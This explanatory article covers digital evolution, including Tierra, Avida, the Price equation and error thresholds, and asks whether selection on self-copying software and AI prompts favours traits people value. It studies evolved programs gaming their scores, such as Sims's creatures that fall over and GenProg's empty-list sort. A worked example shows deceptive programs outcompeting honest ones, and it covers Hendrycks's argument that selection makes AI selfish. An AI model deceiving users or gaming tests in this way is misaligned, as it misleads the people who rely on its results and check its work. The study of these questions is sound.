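# Evolution of self-copying software and whether selection favours traits that matter to humans

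## What it takes for software to evolve

Digital evolution is the change that builds up in a population of programs or other stored information when computers copy them with variations and some versions leave more copies than others. Researchers have studied it for about as long as they have had computers. John von Neumann worked out the logic of a self-copying machine in the late 1940s, and *Evolution in Virtual Worlds* (Taylor, 2014) traces the idea through Nils Barricelli's experiments of the early 1960s to the self-copying programs of the 1990s. The same process can now act on AI models and prompts, the written instructions that steer them.

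Programs that copy themselves with errors and compete may evolve in ways that are good or bad for people. In an 1863 essay, the novelist Samuel Butler predicted that machines would gain supremacy over the world, but would treat people kindly because they would depend on people for their existence. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, built a mathematical model to find out when the second prediction holds. Their answer, like most in this field, depends on conditions that come from evolutionary theory.

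### Variation, heredity and differential reproduction

In *The Units of Selection* (1970), the geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument to three principles: the members of a population differ from one another, the variants survive and reproduce at different rates, and parents that leave more descendants tend to have offspring that do the same. A population evolves as long as all three hold. The principles don't refer to DNA, and Lewontin applied them both to RNA molecules in a test tube and to whole species. Scarcity isn't required either. If two strains of bacteria divide at different speeds, the faster strain's share of the population will grow even when there is more broth than they can use, and a program that copies itself quickly will likewise become common on a half-empty disk.

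The principle about parents and offspring needs a small correction, because a population can evolve even when fitness is not inherited. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, imagines a population in which tall individuals have more offspring in one generation and everybody has equally many in the next. Children inherit their parents' height but not their fitness, and the population still grows taller. Lewontin's later wording avoids this problem by requiring variation, heredity of traits, and differences in the number of offspring.

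Variation is the condition for evolution that software most easily fails to meet, because computers copy so exactly. Most computer viruses spread without any source of mutation, so Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, count them as only a marginal case of natural selection. Experimenters usually have to add the variation themselves. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) did this with twenty AI agents that answered arithmetic problems. The agents all ran on the same large language model and differed only in their prompts. To make a new agent, the experimenters had the model rewrite a parent's prompt, letting it add, drop or reframe sentences. These rewrites are hardly random mutations, but according to Godfrey-Smith, selection can still act on variation that somebody has steered, although it then explains less of the outcome.

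Software needs heredity to evolve, because otherwise a successful program cannot pass on what made it successful. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) filled a simulated world with random 32-byte programs and gave any program that solved an algebra problem more chances to interact with others. The system itself copied nothing, so a program that solved its problem but had no working instructions for copying itself was eventually overwritten by one that had them, and its solution was lost. Heredity need not be perfect, since Godfrey-Smith's standard requires only that parents and offspring resemble each other more than randomly chosen members of the two generations do.

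Differential reproduction is easy to arrange. GenProg, a system described in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), repairs faulty software by breeding patches for it, and patched programs that pass more test cases are likely to have more offspring. Pilgrim and colleagues removed this condition in one set of runs, deleting two of the twenty agents at random each round and replacing them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents. After 25 rounds, an average of only 6.7 of the twenty founding lineages survived, purely by chance (a lineage is a replicator, here a prompt, together with all its descendants). Accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, but the change was too irregular across ten runs to distinguish from chance, and a bias in the rewriting might explain it. To exclude the effects of luck, biologists define fitness as the *expected* number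 of copies a variant leaves, compared with its rivals.

The biologist Richard Dawkins called the thing that persists through all this copying a replicator. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) quotes his 1982 definition, "anything in the universe of which copies are made". Because this includes even a photocopied sheet of paper, Dawkins singled out active replicators, which influence their own chances of being copied. This narrower sense is the useful one for software. A replicator succeeds by lasting a long time, being copied often and being copied accurately. It can be much smaller than the system around it. In the arithmetic experiment, the prompt was the replicator, and the underlying language model never changed.

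These conditions are easy to meet, and much of the argument about AI is over how much meeting them implies. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that AI systems will satisfy Lewontin's conditions and that selection will therefore tend to make them selfish. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems will meet the conditions but deny that this conclusion follows. They argue that a process becomes less Darwinian as foresight guides it, as designers replace small modifications with large leaps, and as innovations pass between lineages, and that AI development has all of these features. They add that breeders can select for docility. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry again argued that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. That seems right as far as it goes, because Lewontin's conditions establish that a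 population can change under selection but not in which direction.

### Designed and emergent fitness

A genetic algorithm is the standard engineering use of digital evolution. The engineer writes a fitness function, a rule for scoring candidates. The computer scores a population, copies the best candidates with random changes, and repeats the cycle, perhaps thousands of times. Lehman and colleagues suggest that an engineer who wants a walking robot might score each controller by how far the robot travels before it falls. People design fitness here by choosing the rule that determines which variants leave copies.

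When people design the fitness score, selection favours whatever the score measures, which may differ from what they wanted. In 1994 Karl Sims bred simulated creatures made of blocks and scored them on their average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. He hoped for limbs or snake-like motion but got tall, rigid creatures that gained speed by falling over. He fixed this by letting each creature settle before the measurement began. In another case, researchers used GenProg to repair a faulty sorting program, which they tested by checking whether the numbers in its output were in order. GenProg evolved a version that always returned an empty list, which passed the test because it contained nothing out of order.

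Software can also evolve without anyone scoring the programs. A digital organism is a program in a virtual computer that carries the instructions for copying itself. In a system without scores, these programs share a block of memory, copy themselves with occasional small errors, and the system clears out older programs when the memory fills. A version that finishes copying sooner, or gets more processor time, leaves more descendants. Its fitness is emergent, because it results from competition in an environment, and it can shift as the competitors change. Thomas Ray, who built the best-known system of this kind in 1991, held that artificial selection can "never be as creative as natural selection", because organisms under a fixed score cannot come up with new ways to exploit one another.

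Taylor, who quotes Ray, thinks this is too simple, because self-copying opens up new kinds of interaction only if the programming language permits them, and a person wrote that language. Some researchers go further and argue that a programmer always fixes part of the reproductive process in advance.

The boundary is blurred in practice too. In an experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues, agents earned and spent a currency, bankrupt agents dropped out, and each replacement descended from one of the five most profitable survivors. The researchers present selection as emerging from a market, but they wrote both the payment scheme and the replacement rule, so it is closer to designed fitness than their description suggests. Godfrey-Smith regards the contrast between natural and artificial selection as unimportant for biological theory. It matters more for human welfare, because somebody who sets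 a score can change it. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios for AI models, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which they do not.

Open-ended evolution is evolution that keeps producing new adaptations without settling into a final state. Researchers do not fully agree on a stricter definition (*Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks*, 2025).

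### How selection moves a trait

The effect of selection on any measurable trait has an exact expression, which George Price published in the early 1970s. The Price equation splits the change in a population's average into a part due to selection and a part covering everything else, such as mutation. Write *z* for the trait, *w* for fitness and *w̄* for the population's mean fitness. The selection part is then

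change in average *z* = Cov(*w* / *w̄*, *z*)

Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. If individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more copies than average, the covariance is positive and the trait spreads. If they tend to leave fewer, the trait becomes less common.

Suppose half of a population of programs is honest, with fitness 1.0, and half is deceptive, with fitness 1.2. Mean fitness is 1.1, so an honest program has relative fitness 1.0/1.1, or about 0.909. If *z* is 1 for an honest program and 0 for a deceptive one, the average of *z* is the honest share. The covariance between relative fitness and *z* is the average of their products minus the product of their averages, or 0.5 × 0.909 − 1 × 0.5 ≈ −0.045. The honest share therefore falls from 50% to about 45.5% in one generation. If the fitnesses stay constant, it falls to about 14% after ten generations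 and about 1% after twenty-five. Deception here is a selfish trait, meaning one that raises its bearer's copying success at a cost to others, whether or not the program has anything like a motive.

With the two fitnesses swapped, the same calculation gives +0.045, so the honest share rises to about 54.5%. The only difference is that honesty now leads to more copies than deception.

Mean fitness rises by the same amount in both cases, from 1.1 to about 1.109. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) uses Price's equation to derive the general result that, without mutation, mean fitness rises each generation by the variance in fitness divided by mean fitness. A population can therefore get steadily fitter while becoming worse for the people around it.

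The remaining part of the equation matters because variation in software is so often deliberate. Suppose that each generation a developer's retraining turns a tenth of the deceptive programs' offspring honest. Selection still cuts the honest share from 50% to 45.5%, but retraining adds back about 5.5 points, bringing it to 50.9%. If this happens every generation, the population settles at 60% honest, even though deceptive programs leave more offspring throughout. Retraining or another outside influence can therefore outweigh selection if it is strong enough and continues.

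Martin Nowak and Roger Highfield have called Price's equation the equivalent of a tautology that fools people into thinking they have modelled something. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, agrees that it is a mathematical identity but defends it as useful. He grants that it cannot by itself follow a population through many rounds of selection, so the forecasts above for ten and twenty-five generations needed the extra assumption that fitnesses stay constant. More importantly, the numbers 1.0 and 1.2 were also assumed, whereas in a real population they depend on who copies what, and why.

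Selection can also change traits that nobody rewards, if they are correlated with traits that are rewarded. In one of Pilgrim and colleagues' markets, agents paid for every token (a chunk of text, roughly a short word) they produced, and wrong answers cost nothing. Token use fell by about half over 25 rounds. Accuracy also fell, from 37% to 10%, because agents that wrote out less working made more mistakes. Token use and accuracy had a correlation of 0.82 across all 1,751 agents in the study. The agents did not know the payment rule, got no feedback and had no memory, so strategy cannot explain the decline.

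### Three kinds of trait that matter to people

Selection may affect the various traits that are "good for us" quite differently. One such trait is usefulness, meaning that a program does the job somebody wants done. Buyers and developers have a direct reason to copy useful software, and selection for usefulness can be strong where they can check the work. When Pilgrim and colleagues fined agents for wrong answers in arithmetic, which is easy to check, accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. Where nobody can readily check an answer, a program may gain as much by seeming useful as by being useful.

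Conduct towards people, including honesty, cooperation, and restraint in the use of power or resources, is a separate matter. A program can do its job superbly while deceiving its user about how it does it, and the user may still copy it. Helpfulness faces a further difficulty in Lo and Zhao's model, where an AI lineage gives up some of its own growth to help people. If the benefits make humanity larger or more capable, and humanity then supports all AI lineages alike, rivals that contributed nothing share the gain and the helpful lineage falls behind. Helping spreads only if people direct enough of their support, such as restoring systems after a failure, to the lineages that helped, and only while AI still needs that support. The result is mathematical and uses no data from actual AI systems, but it follows the same logic as the covariance, because a benefit that reaches every lineage equally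 gives none of them an advantage.

People value some traits for their own sake, among them consciousness, enjoyment and play. These may matter a great deal if programs can have them, even if no human ever notices. Selection acts on such a trait only through its effects on copying. If two programs behave identically and use the same resources, but only one has experiences, the covariance between having experiences and leaving copies is zero, and only chance or mutation will change the programs' shares of the population. A trait that uses resources without producing more copies declines, even if it uses few. A program that leaves 1% fewer copies because it spends time on play would drop from half the population to one hundredth in about 460 generations.

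Enjoyment might instead spread without anyone rewarding it, if it came with a trait that does get programs copied, such as curiosity or persistence, much as accuracy came with longer answers. Accuracy is easy to measure, but there is no accepted test for whether a program enjoys anything. A breeder selecting for enjoyment would have to score some outward sign of it, and could end up with programs that show the sign without the enjoyment, much as happened to Sims with the falling towers.

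## Tierra: self-copying programs competing for memory

Tierra is a simulated computer in which self-copying programs compete for memory and processor time. Thomas Ray, a rain forest ecologist at the University of Delaware, first ran it in January 1990 and presented it in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991). He called the programs creatures, gave them no task and did not score them. He hoped to set off something like the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal forms more than half a billion years ago, but he got a community of programs that lived largely off one another.

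### A computer designed for mutation

Ray first planned to release his programs into the memory of a real computer. Levy (1992) reports in *Artificial life* that Chris Langton and Doyne Farmer, who studied artificial life at Los Alamos, suggested that he simulate an imaginary computer instead. The most urgent reason was that a self-copying program that mutates would be like a computer virus whose code keeps changing, and selection would favour the versions hardest to eradicate. A program written for an imaginary computer cannot run anywhere else, and the real computer treats it as harmless data, like a text file.

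The other reason was that ordinary machine code is brittle. If one bit of a program changes at random, the program almost certainly stops working. Ray (1993), in *An Evolutionary Approach to Synthetic Biology*, looked for the cause by comparing the machine language of Intel processors with the genetic code. DNA has 64 three-letter "words", which stand for 20 amino acids. A machine instruction usually has 16 to 32 bits, which allows tens of thousands to billions of patterns. Most of that variety comes from numbers inside the instructions, such as the memory address a program should jump to. Ray suspected that randomly swapping one pattern for another is much less likely to produce anything meaningful when there are billions of patterns than when there are 64. He acknowledged that he had no data to support this.

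Tierra's language has only 32 five-bit instructions, so every five-bit pattern is a valid instruction. If an operation fails, the processor sets an error flag and goes on to the next instruction. The instructions contain no numbers, so a program that needs the number four has to make it by setting a register (a slot that holds one number) to one and doubling it twice.

Tierra's instructions contain no numbers, so a jump cannot specify an address. Ray borrowed a solution from molecular biology, where molecules with complementary shapes bind to each other. Two of the 32 instructions do nothing when run and serve only as markers, written here as 0 and 1. If a jump is followed by a pattern of markers, which Ray called a template, the system searches outward through memory for the nearest complementary pattern and continues from there. For example, 0001 matches 1110. The search can extend beyond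 the program that made the jump, and most of what later evolved in Tierra depended on this.

### Memory, processor time and death

Ray called the memory the soup, and in most runs it held about 60,000 instructions. Each creature has a block of memory that no other creature can write to, and it can claim a second block in which to build its offspring. Other creatures can read and run the code in these blocks. Each creature has its own virtual processor, with a few registers and an instruction pointer, which marks the instruction to run next. The processors take short turns in a circular queue.

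When the soup is about 80% full, a routine Ray named the reaper starts freeing memory. It kills the creature at the front of a second queue by taking away its memory block and processor, but the dead code stays in the soup until something overwrites it. New creatures join at the back, so the oldest usually die first. Errors can move a creature towards the front, and successfully executing either of two difficult instructions can move it towards the back.

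Tierra introduces variation by flipping a random bit somewhere in the soup about once for every 10,000 instructions the creatures execute. It also flips a bit in about one of every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions they copy. Instructions occasionally misfire too, so that a command to add one adds two or nothing. Ray found that an established community could keep evolving without any of these sources of variation, because some creatures' faulty copying moved pieces of code from one program to another.

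### The ancestor

Ray started each run with a single program of 80 instructions, the ancestor, which he had written only to test the simulator. It works as follows:

1. It searches backwards for the template 1111, which marks its beginning, and forwards for 1110, which marks its end. It subtracts one address from the other to get its length, and keeps its starting address and length in registers.
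2. It claims a free block of memory of that length.
3. It calls its copy procedure, a stretch of code that begins with the template 1100.
4. The copy procedure runs a loop. Each pass copies one instruction into the new block and subtracts one from the number still to copy. If none are left, the loop ends. Otherwise the program moves both addresses forward by one place and jumps back to the top.
5. It divides. The new block gets its own processor, and the parent can no longer write to it. The parent then returns to step 2 without measuring itself again.

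Each pass through the copy loop takes ten processor steps, four of which only move past a template. Copying 80 instructions therefore takes about 800 of the 839 steps in the ancestor's first replication.

Langton and Farmer had warned Ray that the project might take years. On the first night, however, mutants 79 instructions long soon overtook the original program. The programs kept evolving, and Ray told Levy that he never had to write another one.

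### Parasites and immune hosts

Soon a creature of only 45 instructions became common, although it had no copy procedure. Ray shows in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* how one flipped bit can produce it. If the third marker of the template 1100 changes from 0 to 1, the template becomes 1110, the pattern that marks the end of the creature. When the mutant measures itself, it finds this false end first, calculates its length as 45 and copies only its first 45 instructions, which include everything except the copy procedure.

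Such an offspring cannot reproduce alone. But when it calls for the template 1100, the system searches the surrounding memory, usually up to 200 to 400 instructions away, and may find the template inside a complete creature. The small creature's processor then runs its neighbour's copy procedure. Its registers still hold its own starting address and length, so the neighbour's code copies the small creature. Ray called the small creature a parasite and its neighbour a host. The parasite copies 45 instructions instead of 80, so it reproduces almost twice as fast.

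The host loses little directly, because the parasite uses its own processor time, but the two compete for memory. As parasites multiply, hosts become scarce, and many parasites no longer have a copy procedure within reach. Their failed calls count as errors, which move them up the reaper's queue, and they die. The hosts then recover, and the cycle repeats. Predator and prey populations in nature can rise and fall in the same way.

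Parasites also kept the community diverse. In one experiment Ray turned mutation off and stocked a soup with hosts of twenty different lengths. After 30 million instructions only the eight shortest remained. When he repeated the experiment with one type of parasite added, sixteen lengths survived, including the parasite's.

Some hosts that were 79 instructions long were resistant to parasites. Ray placed a 45-instruction parasite between two of them, and it reproduced a little before dying out. The same parasite could coexist with the ancestor indefinitely. Levy explains that immune hosts stopped keeping a record of their size and location after reproducing. A parasite that ran their code lost its own record and could not copy itself again. The host had to measure itself again each time it reproduced, which took processor time. Levy adds that the defence made hosts longer, but the immune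 hosts in Ray's test were one instruction shorter than the ancestor.

Immunity did not always last. Ray tested fifteen types of 51-instruction parasite against an immune host, and one was able to coexist with it. Ray (1994) explains in *Digital Evolution as a Complex System* that parasites could overcome this defence by measuring themselves before every replication, as the immune hosts did.

### Hyper-parasites, cooperation and cheating

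Some hosts went beyond immunity and took over the parasites' processors. Ray called these hosts hyper-parasites. One that he analysed was 80 instructions long and differed from the ancestor in 19 of them. Two changes allowed it to take over a processor. First, its copy procedure jumped to the hyper-parasite's own reproduction code instead of returning control to the program that had called it. Second, the hyper-parasite measured itself again after every replication, which wrote its own address and length into the registers of the processor running its code. A parasite that used the copy procedure therefore copied itself once, and after that its processor made only hyper-parasites.

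These creatures drove the parasites to extinction, leaving a population of close relatives. Among these, Ray found creatures of 61 instructions that could reproduce only in groups. To measure itself again, such a creature jumps to a template at the end of its code instead of the beginning. This works only if a similar creature sits just before it in memory. The jump then lands in the neighbour's last few instructions, and the processor runs past them into the beginning of the creature that jumped.

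Ray called this sociality and pointed out that biologists expect cooperation among relatives. He thought these creatures gained mainly by becoming 24% shorter than the ancestor. They had cut their templates from four markers to three, which left only eight possible templates, and using a neighbour's template helped them cope with the shortage. This is cooperation only in a limited sense. The neighbour gives up nothing, because the creature that made the jump uses its own processor to do the work.

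Even so, cheaters of just 27 instructions appeared in the gaps between social creatures and exploited the arrangement. As a social creature's processor passed from one neighbour to the next, it ran through the cheater's code, which put the cheater's own address and length into the registers. The cheater then returned control to the social creature at a point just after the self-measurement, so the registers kept the cheater's values and the processor copied the cheater. This trait is selfish because the cheater reproduces with processor time that the social creature would otherwise have used for its own offspring.

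The sequence from the first parasites to the cheaters took about a billion executed instructions. Ray showed that mutually beneficial partnerships could survive in Tierra, though he never established whether they could evolve there. He cut the ancestor by hand into two overlapping programs of 46 and 64 instructions. Neither could reproduce alone, but together they formed a stable pair.

### Why short programs won

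Ray reports that creatures that could reproduce on their own also shrank overnight, from 80 instructions to as few as 22. The 22-instruction creature needed 146 processor steps for its first replication, compared with the ancestor's 839, making it 5.75 times as efficient. Much of the reduction came from having fewer instructions to copy, and the rest came from a copying loop that took six steps per instruction instead of ten.

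In some runs, the programs never got that far and stopped shrinking at 27 or 30 instructions, however long the run continued. Programs shrank fastest when mutation affected about one in four of them each generation. At higher mutation rates, whole communities sometimes died out because too few offspring inherited working code.

Short programs won because of how Ray shared out processor time. He could make the length of a creature's turn proportional to its size *L* raised to a power *p*. Copying takes a number of steps roughly proportional to *L*, so

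turns needed for one copy ∝ *L* / *L*^*p* = *L*^(1 − *p*)

If *p* is 0, every creature gets equal turns, so a creature half as long as another needs half as many turns to reproduce. If *p* is 1, length doesn't affect the number of turns needed. If *p* is above 1, longer creatures reproduce in fewer turns.

The size that creatures evolved depended on this setting. With selection for large size, they usually grew to several hundred instructions, and in one run they passed 23,000. In the long size-neutral runs, creatures stayed close to the ancestor's length for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions, then jumped to between 400 and 800 instructions in length within another one or two million. Even under selection for small size, length mattered only because it affected speed. In paired contests, creatures 79 instructions long took about six million executed instructions to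 eliminate rivals 93 long. They eliminated a rival 89 long in under one million, because it took about 40% more steps than normal to reproduce.

Creatures also exploited the rule for allotting processor time. In one run, the length of a creature's turn was proportional to the memory it claimed, not the code it used. Ray found a creature with 36 instructions that claimed a block of 72, and so received twice the processor time for its size. The same creature copied three instructions on each pass through its loop, which reduced the number of checks and jumps. Human programmers already used this technique, called "unrolling the loop", but nobody had put it into Tierra.

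### How much of the fitness was emergent

Ray wrote no rules for parasitism, immunity or cheating into his program. A creature's success depended heavily on its neighbours, as the 45-instruction parasite shows. It outbred the ancestor when hosts were plentiful and failed when they were scarce. It died out among immune hosts, and hyper-parasites used its processor to copy themselves. Its code was the same in every case, so no fixed score for that code could have predicted how many copies it would leave.

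By contrast, the shrinkage to 22 instructions followed from Ray's decision to give every creature equal turns, because a program that needed fewer steps to copy itself was then bound to do better. He could have created much the same pressure with a genetic algorithm that scored programs by their replication time. Ray told Levy that selection at first followed "the size bias we set up", before creatures began to exploit one another.

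Ray's choices also shaped how parasites exploited their hosts. He protected each creature's memory from overwriting but let other creatures run its code, without which parasites could not have borrowed anything. The limit on template searches determined how close a parasite had to be to its host. The reaper penalised errors, which is why parasites without hosts died quickly. Ray acknowledged that the operating system and the instruction set determine which interactions are possible, including those between parasites and hosts. This supports Taylor's point about the limits set by the programming language.

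Ray also supplied the first replicator, a working program in a language he had designed to withstand mutation, so Tierra cannot show how self-copying might begin. In 1991 he concluded that it was "rather easy to create life". Two years later he conceded that the original experiment had taught him nothing about what makes a language evolvable, because he had tried only one and it had worked. *A Computational Approach to Evolutionary Biology* (Ray, 1995) compared four instruction sets. Programs could shrink to 30% of their ancestor's length with the original set, but only to 57% with another.

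Fitness in Tierra was therefore partly emergent. Ray set the penalty for size and the rules for memory and death, but within those rules a trait's value depended on what else had evolved. He could not have predicted the cheaters from his settings, although he could have prevented them by changing those settings.

Ray described Tierra's creatures as "wild" algorithms that did no useful work. He quotes a warning from Peter Cariani, a researcher who studied emergence, that systems which evolve their own criteria for success would not serve human purposes, because those criteria might diverge from ours. Ray proposed inserting pieces of practical software into the creatures' code and giving them processor time according to how well that software performed.

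## Avida: digital organisms that are paid to compute

Avida is a software platform in which self-copying programs can earn extra processor time by performing logic operations. Charles Ofria, Chris Adami and C. Titus Brown designed the first version at Caltech in 1993, inspired by Tierra. As in Tierra, the programs copy themselves one instruction at a time, make occasional errors and compete for space. But experimenters can also reward abilities unrelated to copying, so people partly determine a program's fitness. Researchers have used Avida in hundreds of studies, according to *Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration*.

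### How Avida differs from Tierra

Tierra's parasites depended on a rule that let one program run another's code. Avida gives each organism its own memory, and by default no other organism can read, change or run its contents. The organisms live on a grid, often of 3,600 cells. Each offspring goes into a cell chosen at random from its parent's cell and the eight around it, and any organism already there dies.

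Each organism has its own virtual processor, and some processors run faster than others. In the set-up that Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) describe in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, the speed is proportional to the length of the organism's genome (its list of instructions) multiplied by its rewards for logic functions. Its expected rate of reproduction is therefore

fitness = (genome length / instructions executed per offspring) × (product of rewards)

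The first factor measures how efficiently the organism copies itself. Longer programs get proportionally more processor time, so being short is no advantage in itself, as in Ray's size-neutral runs. The second factor depends on rewards that the researchers set. An organism takes in 32-bit strings, and its processor speeds up if it outputs the correct result of one of nine logic functions. Every bit must be correct, and repeating a function brings no further reward.

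The only logic operation in Avida's 26-instruction language is NAND, which gives 0 when both inputs are 1 and gives 1 otherwise. An organism has to build the other functions by combining NANDs with instructions that move data around. The reward doubles with each additional NAND that a function requires:

| Functions | Fewest NANDs needed | Processor speed multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| NOT, NAND | 1 | 2 |
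| AND, OR-NOT | 2 | 4 |
| OR, AND-NOT | 3 | 8 |
| NOR, XOR | 4 | 16 |
| EQU | 5 | 32 |

EQU, short for "equals", gives 1 wherever the two inputs agree and 0 wherever they differ.

The rewards multiply, so an organism that performs all nine functions runs 2^25 (about 34 million) times as fast as an equally long one that performs none. Avida's organisms still have to copy themselves, but once a population has working copiers, most of the large differences in fitness come from the rewards for performing these functions.

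### How the EQU function evolved

Lenski, a biologist known for his work on evolving bacteria, and his colleagues used Avida to study an old problem in evolutionary theory. Darwin thought that complex organs such as the eye must have evolved through many simpler stages. Most of those stages are extinct in nature, but in Avida the researchers could save every intermediate form.

Each population started with 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction program that could reproduce but could not perform any logic function. Fifteen of its instructions did the copying, and the other 35 were filler. Each copied instruction had a 0.25% chance of changing into another, and each new genome had a 5% chance of gaining an instruction and a 5% chance of losing one. Offspring therefore had 0.225 mutations on average. Each run lasted long enough for the ancestor to have reproduced almost 16,000 times.

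EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. The shortest program the researchers could write for it by hand had 19 instructions. No single mutation could give the ancestor even the simplest function.

When the researchers rewarded only EQU, none of 50 populations evolved it, although these populations went through more genomes (an average of 21.5 million, compared with 12.2 million when all the functions were rewarded). In other runs, they withheld the reward for one or two of the simpler functions, testing every possible choice. EQU evolved in 124 of these 360 populations, or 34%, which is not clearly different from the original 46%. Populations therefore needed rewards for some of the simpler functions to evolve EQU, but no particular one was essential.

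In one lineage, EQU appeared at the 111th step in which an offspring differed from its parent. The first organism to perform it had 60 instructions, and replacing any one of 35 of them with a blank destroyed the ability. Twenty-two of those 35 were also necessary for simpler functions, so most of the instructions EQU needed were already in use.

Eighteen of the 111 steps were harmful when they happened. Most reduced fitness by less than 3%, but the step just before EQU knocked out the NAND function and cut fitness by more than half. Only two organisms ever had that genome. One of them produced the mutant that could perform EQU, and this mutant lost EQU when the researchers reversed the harmful mutation. The same thing happened in two other populations. Lenski and colleagues point out that asexual reproduction may have helped, because it keeps a harmful mutation together with the later one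 that makes it useful.

The researchers anticipated the complaint that they had "stacked the deck" by rewarding simpler functions on which EQU could build. They replied that evolutionary theory requires this, and that EQU never evolved without those rewards. This is a convincing defence of Darwin's argument, but it also means that EQU spread because the researchers rewarded it and enough of the steps leading to it. In 20 of the 23 populations, the mutation that produced EQU would have lowered fitness if EQU had not been rewarded, usually because it broke something else. The researchers chose EQU as the target, and selection found routes to it that ranged from 51 to 721 steps.

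### Complexity driven by parasites

Complex functions can also evolve in Avida when they earn no more than simple ones. Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014), in *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, let organisms obtain resources by performing any of the nine functions, with no bonus for difficulty. Because Avida keeps each organism's memory separate, the researchers had to introduce parasites and write a rule for infection. A parasite could infect a host if they shared at least one function, and it then took 80% of the host's processor time.

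Every population started with hosts that could perform only NOT. EQU evolved in 17 of the 50 host populations with parasites and in none of the 50 without them. Average complexity rose slightly even without parasites, because hosts that could perform no function could not reproduce, so any viable change in complexity had to be an increase.

Hosts benefited from a new function because existing parasites could not infect them through it. Zaman and colleagues found that individual parasites often kept four or five functions, including ones that few current hosts used, so a host that returned to an old function was still vulnerable. The functions that no parasite had yet matched were usually the difficult ones, so hosts tended to evolve harder functions instead of going back and forth between NOT and NAND.

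The researchers tested this explanation by removing parts of the process. They first replaced the populations with a series of contests between one resistant host and one parasite, so that no variety of parasites could build up. Hosts then became no more complex than they did without parasites. In a second set of runs, the researchers froze the mix of parasites as it had been halfway through an earlier experiment, and in a third they replayed the earlier changes in that mix regardless of how the new hosts evolved. In these last two sets, hosts became more complex than hosts without parasites, but less complex than hosts whose parasites could respond to them. The strongest increase required a varied parasite population that kept evolving along with its hosts.

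Parasites also changed how hosts could evolve. Mutations that switched a host from one function to another in a single step were more than ten times as common in populations that had evolved with parasites. The descendants of these hosts could quickly escape parasites.

Competition can therefore produce sophisticated abilities that nobody asked for, but those abilities may not be useful to people. The hosts performed EQU because it kept parasites out, and when the researchers removed the parasites halfway through a run, complexity fell.

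### When slower copiers win

In both experiments, the researchers kept the mutation rate per instruction fixed. This rate affects which organisms win, and sometimes the fastest copiers lose. Caltech calls this "survival of the flattest" in its account of an experiment that Claus Wilke and colleagues published in 2001. They evolved two populations from each of 40 Avida ancestors, one with four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the organisms from the low-mutation population replicated more than 1.5 times as fast as their counterparts. The researchers then had these 12 pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. The faster organism won at low rates, but in every pair the slower one won once the rate was high enough.

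The name comes from the fitness landscape, in which similar genomes lie close together and height represents replication rate. The fast organisms sat on high, narrow peaks, where most mutations did serious damage. The slow ones sat on lower, flatter peaks, where their mutant offspring replicated nearly as fast as their parents.

A small model in *Quasispecies Made Simple* by Bull, Meyers and Lachmann (2005) shows why the winner changes. The winner is the type that leaves more offspring of its own type. That number is *w*(1 − *μ*), where *w* is the total number of offspring and *μ* is the fraction lost to mutation. Suppose the fast type has three offspring and the slow type two, but the fast type loses twice as large a fraction. If the slow type loses 10%, the fast type wins by 2.4 to 1.8. If the slow type loses 25%, the two tie at 1.5. If it loses 30%, the slow type wins by 1.4 to 1.2.

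Comas, Moya and González-Candelas (2005), in *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms*, repeated the contests and confirmed the result under the original conditions. They also found that the mutation rate at which the winner changed depended on the random priorities that Avida gives organisms at the start. Wilke's team had used the same priorities in every contest between a given pair. When Comas and colleagues drew new ones each time, the average rate for this change rose from about 1.4 to about 2.0 mutations per genome, and one of the 12 pairs showed no clear pattern. They doubted that the figures applied to real RNA viruses, which usually have about one mutation per genome or fewer.

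The effect also occurs outside Avida. In *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, the share of mutations that were lethal fell as populations of neural networks evolved at a high mutation rate.

### The error threshold

The chemist Manfred Eigen showed in 1971 that if copying is too inaccurate, selection cannot maintain even the best genome. Suppose that this genome has *L* instructions, that each has a probability *u* of being miscopied, and that the genome reproduces *σ* times as fast as its mutants. A fraction (1 − *u*)^*L* of its offspring are exact copies. It can hold its place only if

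*σ*(1 − *u*)^*L* > 1

Taking logarithms, and using the fact that ln(1 − *u*) is close to −*u* when *u* is small, gives

*u* < ln(*σ*) / *L*

For a genome of 100 instructions that reproduces twice as fast as its mutants, the limit is ln(2)/100, or about 0.7% per instruction. At an error rate of 0.5%, about 61% of offspring are exact copies, and 2 × 0.61 is 1.22, so the genome persists. At 1%, only 37% are exact and the product is 0.73, which is below 1, so the genome disappears. Doubling the genome's length halves the error rate it can tolerate, unless its advantage rises from twofold to fourfold. A useful trait that depends on a long stretch of exact code is therefore hard to keep when copying is error-prone, even if it helps the organism a great deal.

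The formula assumes one best genome, with every other genome equally inferior. *On the behavior of the leading eigenvalue of Eigen's evolutionary matrices* (2014) derives it for this case and warns that the threshold is hard to define rigorously. In practice, some mutations are neutral, meaning they make no difference. If half of all mutations were neutral, the limit in the example would roughly double, to 1.4%, according to a formula in *Phenotypic error threshold; additivity and epistasis in RNA evolution*. This may be why complicated behaviour still evolved and persisted when Clune, Goldsby and colleagues ran Avida with 100-instruction genomes for *Selective pressures for accurate altruism targeting* (2010). Their error rate was 0.75%, slightly above the limit calculated without neutral mutations.

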